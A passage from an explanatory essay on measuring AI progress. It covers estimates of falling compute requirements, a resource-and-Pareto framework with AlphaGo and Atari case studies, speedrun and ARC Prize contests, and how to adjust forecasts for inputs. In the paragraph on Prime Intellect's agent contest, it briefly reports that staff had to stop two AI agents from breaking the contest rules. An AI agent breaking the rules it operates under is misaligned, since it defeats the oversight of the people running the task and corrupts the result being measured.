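Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were responsible for most of Scher's result. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah then withdrew that objection.

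Shah still thought Scher's figures were too high as a measure of catch-up progress. Later developers had more opportunity to prepare for the benchmarks, and the index used each model's score with the most reasoning, so some of the reduction in training compute came from using more compute on each answer. But he agreed that threefold a year was too low.

Scher and Shah made similar forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index and took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher predicted that within a year a model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold fall. Shah predicted about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a 13-fold fall.

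### Why the estimates disagree

Anson Ho reviewed these and other estimates in Epoch AI's 2026 essay. His best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Unlike his 2024 estimate, this figure includes post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason.

| Study | Models | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
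|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers since 2012 | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012 to 2023, before post-training | 2.8-fold | 1.5 to 64 (90%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Most capable models, without distilled ones | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (three families) |
| Scher | Models that match earlier ones, 2023 to 2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) |
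| Epoch AI | Recent language models, with post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The studies disagree partly because they measure performance differently. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predicted a fixed text, and post-training does little to improve that. Benchmark scores rise with post-training, data that resemble the questions, and longer reasoning, so a rate based on benchmarks can be higher even for the same models and years.

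The studies also treat distilled models differently. The Rosetta Stone team tried to exclude them, while Scher included them. Including them suits a measure of catch-up progress but not of progress by the best models.

The estimate also depends on the method. Rosetta Stone used almost the same direct method as Scher and found a median of about 10-fold a year, with a range of 2-fold to 400-fold. The paper reports this result in an appendix and treats it as less reliable than its main estimate. Scher pointed out that the main estimate derives k from only 12 Meta models, while the direct method uses many more. Neither method is clearly better, since the direct method also depends heavily on a few models, the record-holders.

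Progress may also have accelerated after 2023, but these studies differ too much to show it. A 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, which Ho's review includes, was still 3-fold a year, with an interval of 2-fold to 40-fold.

Ho is somewhat reassured that different approaches all suggest a several-fold fall each year. However, the estimates are not independent. Ho was an author on three of the five in the table, and Scher used Epoch AI's compute figures. All five also rely on historical records in which developers chose their own inputs, so Whitfill's criticism applies to each to some extent.

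Ho checks the higher rates by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model released almost six years later. At 10-fold a year, training would have become nearly a million times more efficient over that period, compared with about 700 times at 3-fold a year. The two designs are fairly similar, and Ho doubts that changes in design could account for a factor of a million. Ho thinks much of it must come from better data and from methods whose advantage grows with compute.

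## Reporting inputs beside the score, and choosing what to adjust for

Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 2 to 50 each year, a range too wide for many forecasts. Instead of relying on a single rate, an analyst can report a system's inputs beside its score and let readers weigh the inputs themselves.

### Eight resources and a utility formula

*Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues, 2018) proposed describing a system by its performance, written ψ (psi), and its use of eight resources. The proposal develops the idea of several "states of the art" from Brundage, one of the paper's six authors. The examples below come from a 2022 revision, *Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI*.

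| Resource | Example |
|---|---|
| Data | Live traffic information for a self-driving car |
| Knowledge | A user's ranking of which mistakes a spam filter must avoid |
| Software | The SAT solver and libraries behind a planning program |
| Hardware | A drone's 3D radar |
| Manipulation (human intervention) | Recalibrating a robot by hand |
| Computation | Calculating every distance in a nearest-neighbour classifier |
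| Network | Online connections for a fleet of delivery drones |
| Calendar time | The weeks of use a digital assistant needs to find patterns |

The revision adds energy and "load", which covers a model's size and memory use. The categories overlap, for example because labelled data are partly human work.

If a user can put a value on performance and a price on each resource, the list reduces to one number:

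U = B(ψ) − Σ C_x(r_x)

B(ψ) is the benefit of the performance to that user, r_x is the amount of resource x, and C_x(r_x) is what that amount costs them. This form assumes the benefit does not depend on the resources. That would be wrong for a fraud detector, for example, because a correct warning is worth less the later it comes.

Adapting a system to each user adds a recurring cost to the one-time cost of building it. If a system costs C to build and C_j to adapt for user j, the total is C + Σ C_j, and the average cost per user approaches the average cost of adaptation as the number of users grows. Early speech recognition needed hours of adjustment for each user, and later systems did not. A system can also burden people outside the company that uses it. Firms that replaced call-centre staff with automated phone menus saved wages, but their customers lost time and became frustrated.

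### The Pareto surface

Often nobody knows the benefit or the prices, or they differ between users. In those cases, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues look for Pareto-optimal systems. A system is Pareto-optimal if no other system is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Together these systems form the Pareto surface.

In an invented example, four systems take the same test. Labour costs $2,000 a week. The last three columns show each system's net value, in thousands of dollars, to buyers who place different values on a point on the test.

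| System | Score | Compute | Human work | $5,000 a point | $10,000 a point | $20,000 a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | $2,000 | 2 weeks | 294 | 594 | 1,194 |
| 2 | 70 | $10,000 | 40 weeks | 260 | 610 | 1,310 |
| 3 | 68 | $20,000 | 45 weeks | 230 | 570 | 1,250 |
| 4 | 75 | $100,000 | 40 weeks | 195 | 570 | 1,320 |

System 3 is off the surface because system 2 scores higher with less compute and less work, so no set of prices could make it the best choice. Systems 1, 2 and 4 are each best for one of the buyers. If system 4 came out first, a list of record scores would show no progress when systems 1 and 2 appeared, even though two of the three buyers would switch to them.

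Martínez-Plumed and colleagues would still count some systems slightly below the surface as progress. Such a system may be useful because its settings let users trade one resource for another, or it may work so differently from its rivals that it could overtake them if the dominant approach stalls.

The surface becomes less informative as analysts add resources. Suppose 20 systems had unrelated rankings on performance and all eight resources. Any given system would have a 1 in 512 chance of beating another on all nine measures. Among the 380 ordered pairs, that would happen less than once on average, so nearly every system would be on the surface. Real rankings are related, but an analyst still has to decide which few resources matter.

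### What the AlphaGo and Atari papers left out

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues checked which resources DeepMind had reported for five Go programs. They considered network use and calendar time irrelevant here.

| | AlphaGo Fan | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Knowledge | partly | partly | partly | partly | partly |
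| Software | partly | no | no | partly | no |
| Hardware | no | no | no | no | no |
| Manipulation | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Computation | yes | partly | partly | yes | partly |
| Performance | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly |

They apparently counted AlphaGo's processors as computation, which would explain why hardware is missing throughout. With so many gaps, they could compare the programs only on Elo rating, compute and human input. They converted between chips at fixed rates, such as 36 GPUs to one second-generation TPU, and measured human input by the rating of the players a program had learned from. That measure doesn't reflect how many human games the program used.

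In the 2018 version, AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero formed the surface. In the revision, AlphaGo Master replaced AlphaGo Lee, although DeepMind had not changed any of the programs. AlphaGo Fan was off the surface in both versions because AlphaGo Zero was stronger, needed no human games and used less compute. According to the revision, however, its compute figures exclude self-play because some of the papers did not make that compute clear. Self-play took most of AlphaGo Zero's effort, so including it could put AlphaGo Fan on the surface.

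AlphaZero was off the surface in both versions. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues explain that it mattered because it was general, playing chess and shogi as well as Go. Their framework can represent this generality because ψ may have several components. If ψ included chess and shogi ratings, no program limited to Go could beat AlphaZero on every measure. Given Hernandez and Brown's later estimate of its compute, AlphaZero may also have belonged on the surface for Go alone.

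The second case study covered 20 systems for playing Atari games. None of the papers reported hardware, 18 left out software, and 17 gave only partial information on compute. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues filled the gaps with rough estimates based on the type of method or on comparisons in later papers. The surface included variants of REACTOR, which had high scores, and Best Linear, a much simpler method that used little compute. Atari researchers paid little attention to compute at first and later focused more on efficiency, whereas Go research mainly moved towards higher ratings.

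Combining two systems to get intermediate performance does not always take an intermediate amount of compute. For Atari, one system can train on half the games and another on the rest, so both the score and the compute are averages. A Go player who alternates between two programs also gets an average result, but needs enough compute to train both.

The revision also tried the method on image classifiers and voice assistants. Papers on image classifiers gave compute in units that were hard to compare, such as training time or operations per image. For Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Assistant, the companies' documentation did not directly report any of the relevant resources, and no clear surface emerged.

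### Contests with fixed inputs

Contest organisers can fix some inputs by rule, so nobody has to estimate them afterwards. The NanoGPT speedrun, whose records Jordan keeps in *modded-nanogpt*, is a race to train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The clock stops when the model's loss on a set of web text falls to 3.28, the level of a GPT-2 model that Karpathy reproduced. Entrants may not change the stream of training text.

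Karpathy's version took 45 minutes in early 2024. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* puts the record at about 3 minutes in January 2025 and 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. In June 2026 it fell from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to a researcher's post on Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026). Training became 35 times faster in a little over two years, but it sped up 15 times in roughly the first year and only 2.3 times in the next 17 months. A forecaster who extended the early pace would have greatly overestimated later progress. The early gains were probably larger because the first entrants were improving a program that nobody had yet optimised for speed.

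*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) sorts the early records by type of change. Grouping its figures shows which types of change cut the record time from 45 to 7.8 minutes.

| Change | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Network design | 2.15-fold |
| Tuned learning rate and rotary embeddings | 1.43-fold |
| New optimiser (Muon) and improvements to it | 1.41-fold |
| Parallel processing, newer software library, lower-precision numbers | 1.33-fold |

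A new record time can come from better learning or from faster code. *Progress over Points* (2025) argues that a new record strongly implies an innovation in language modelling. This was true of Muon, which Kimi K2's developers later used to train their much larger model. But *Aster* (2026) reports that an AI system of the same name cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by refining low-level code and avoiding unnecessary recalculation. The test environment in *Progress over Points* helps to separate the two sources of improvement by timing each part of the training program.

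Entrants can use as much labour and as many trial runs as they like. Prime Intellect had two AI agents compete in a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. Its staff intervened about 100 times, which the step count does not reflect. They mostly checked on the agents, but also restarted them or stopped them breaking the rules. In one important intervention, they told the agents to keep improving on each new record instead of stopping once they had beaten 3,500 steps.

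Other contests fix different inputs. Q Labs' Slowrun ranks models by loss in separate tracks for 15 minutes of training on eight H100s, one hour, and unlimited compute. Each track has its own state of the art, in Brundage's sense. The guide to OpenAI's Parameter Golf limits record submissions to ten minutes of training and another ten of evaluation, so entrants cannot raise their scores with unlimited test-time compute.

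Rules meant to control an input can also fail to capture it. The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge (unrelated to ARC Prize) counts FLOP with a software tool. At first the organisers counted time spent on computation outside the tool against entrants. They later limited that time to 0.4 seconds per network and banned any meaningful calculation during it, as AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* explains.

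ARC Prize limits the cost of running a system. To win the grand prize in its 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the original ARC-AGI puzzles, a system had to reach 85% accuracy at about $2.50 a task. The rules also barred internet access, which excluded commercial models. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues report in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that the best of 1,455 teams reached 24% at $0.20 a task. Outside the contest, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 a task, and a harness that repeatedly refined its answers raised this to 54% at $31, 38 times the cost.

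Chollet and colleagues concluded that engineering was the main obstacle to higher accuracy on these puzzles, while efficiency still required new scientific ideas. But a limit on running costs does not cover work done beforehand, and the winning team had relied heavily on synthetic training data. The contest also gave prizes for papers, which can reward unusual methods with low scores. The top paper prize, $50,000, was twice the prize for the highest score and went to a paper on a network with 7 million parameters that scored 8%. Another paper prize went to CompressARC, which used no training data except the puzzle it was solving and scored 4%. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues' argument for diversity would support such prizes.

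ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page says the 2026 contest keeps the ban on internet access and requires prizewinners to publish their code and methods. Publication lets others measure some inputs that the rules do not fix.

### Choosing an adjustment to suit the question

Brundage argued in 2015 that the purpose of a model of progress should determine what it measures. The same milestone may need a full adjustment for one purpose and none for another.

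| Question | Hold equal | Leave in |
|---|---|---|
| Have algorithms improved? | Training and test-time compute, data and tuning, at a stated scale | The change of method |
| When will a capability first exist? | Nothing | Every input that developers are likely to use |
| When will it be cheap? | The level of performance | Cheaper chips, distillation and the work of adapting the system |
| Has a trend broken? | Any input that departed from its own trend | The usual growth in inputs |

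Discounting compute can mislead a forecaster who wants to know when a capability will first exist. Suppose the best system scores 70 on a test, and the capability corresponds to a score of 83. Better algorithms add 3 points a year, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points. If developers increase compute fivefold each year, that adds another 3.5 points a year, and the score reaches 83 in two years. A forecaster who counted only the gains from algorithms would expect it to take more than four years. The forecast would be more than two years late, even if every estimate behind it was correct.

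That later date applies to an organisation whose compute never grows, which would wait more than four years if it started from the same score. If growth in compute slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the first system would arrive after about 2.6 years. A forecaster of first arrival still needs to know how much each input contributes, to project each one separately, but should then add the contributions together.

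For questions about cost, the forecaster should fix the performance and follow what users pay. Catch-up progress measures the fall in training compute, but users may also pay for adaptation, supervision and robots. Brundage pointed out that buyers may also care about the worst case. A company may reject a system that almost always outperforms people but occasionally fails in a way no person would. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues add that governments have reason to watch the low-cost end of the surface, because a powerful capability may become available to malicious actors.

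To test for a break in a trend, an analyst has to compare the result with what the old trend predicts for the inputs actually used. In the invented field, the expected score after one year is 76.5. Suppose a new system scores 80, but its developer increased compute 25-fold instead of fivefold. The extra compute explains the entire 3.5-point difference, so there is no sign of unusually fast progress in algorithms. The next forecast depends on whether anyone can increase compute 25-fold again.

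Brundage was unsure whether AlphaGo had broken such an adjusted trend. Progress in computer Go had slowed in the preceding years, then accelerated in the months before DeepMind's announcement as other programs adopted neural networks. Expert surprise was poor evidence of a break, because no one had surveyed experts rigorously. Rémi Coulom, who designed Crazy Stone, had expected another decade of work. But Michael Bowling, a specialist in game-playing programs, told Brundage about a year before AlphaGo's announcement that he expected it to take five years at most.

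### The case against adjusting too much

Inputs enable one another, so removing one can leave a system that nobody would have built. Brundage thought the AlphaGo project might have begun to make sense only around 2016, when hardware was fast enough. An estimate of AlphaGo's strength on 1996 computers would be a poor measure of DeepMind's achievement, because DeepMind would have designed a different system for those machines.

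An algorithm's ability to benefit from more compute is also a discovery. In the SAT experiment, MapleSat19 gained far more from newer hardware than Grasp did, so an analyst who subtracted the effect of hardware would remove most of its advantage. Brundage saw AlphaGo as a sign of this scalability. He suggested that if DeepMind had started ten or twenty years later, hardware might have taken the same algorithms from amateur to superhuman strength in a single step, a jump that a forecaster who discounted hardware would miss.

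Analysts can also bias the record by adjusting only impressive results. Suppose a new method truly adds 10 points at normal levels of compute. One team tests it with ten times as much compute and gains 15 points, and another tests it with a tenth as much and gains 5. The average, 10, is correct. If critics reduce the 15 to 10 because of the extra compute but leave the 5 alone, the average falls to 7.5, and the method looks a quarter less useful than it is. Adjusting this way is tempting because record-setting results attract scrutiny, while few people ask whether a disappointing system had too little compute.

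There is no neutral list of inputs to discount. People disagree about when a large amount of data or built-in knowledge counts as cheating, as Martínez-Plumed and colleagues note. They think the answer depends mainly on what the resource costs, which varies between users.

These objections are good reasons not to treat an adjusted score as the true size of a milestone, but they are weaker reasons to avoid adjusting at all. An analyst can choose the inputs and reference levels before seeing the results, apply the same correction to strong and weak systems, and publish the original scores alongside the adjusted ones. The analyst can also report the gain from extra compute as a separate finding instead of just subtracting it. When inputs reinforce each other, the analyst can give the algorithm's effect at two or more levels of compute, as the SAT experiment did.

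Reporting more inputs also takes work, and *Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI* acknowledges that researchers and reviewers may resent that work. In response, it notes that computer scientists once neglected fairness too and now have many ways to measure it. Commercial secrecy is a harder obstacle, because developers of the strongest models rarely disclose even their training compute.

### Forecasts for stated levels of effort, data and hardware

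Brundage applied the same thinking before a milestone is reached, calling for regular forecasts at different levels of effort, data and hardware. He found some support for this in his review of earlier research, where quantitative technology forecasts had generally done better than qualitative ones and, in AI, predictions from models had done better than intuition.

The table below shows how such a forecast could look for the invented field, with the expected score in two years. It assumes that data grows in step with compute, and that better algorithms add 3 points a year if research effort keeps growing and 2 points a year if it stays constant.

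| Yearly growth in compute | Research effort keeps growing | Research effort stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 83 | 81 |
| 2.5-fold | 80 | 78 |
| None | 76 | 74 |

A reader who expects a chip shortage can use a lower row without rejecting the rest of the forecast. The table also makes errors easier to diagnose. Suppose compute grows 2.5-fold a year, research effort keeps growing, and the score is 79. A forecaster who had published only the figure 83 would see just a 4-point error. The table shows that 3 of those points came from expecting too much compute and 1 from misjudging what the inputs would achieve.

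Parts of Brundage's proposal now exist. Scher and Shah each predicted how little training compute a model would need to reach a fixed score within a year. Forethought has compared past algorithmic progress with what it might have been at constant compute, which gives forecasters a starting point for predicting progress under a compute cap. Epoch AI tracks compute growth, though mainly actual growth rather than growth under alternative assumptions. There still seem to be no regular forecasts for each field that vary effort, data and hardware together. Data and effort would be the hardest to include, because developers publish even less about them than about compute.
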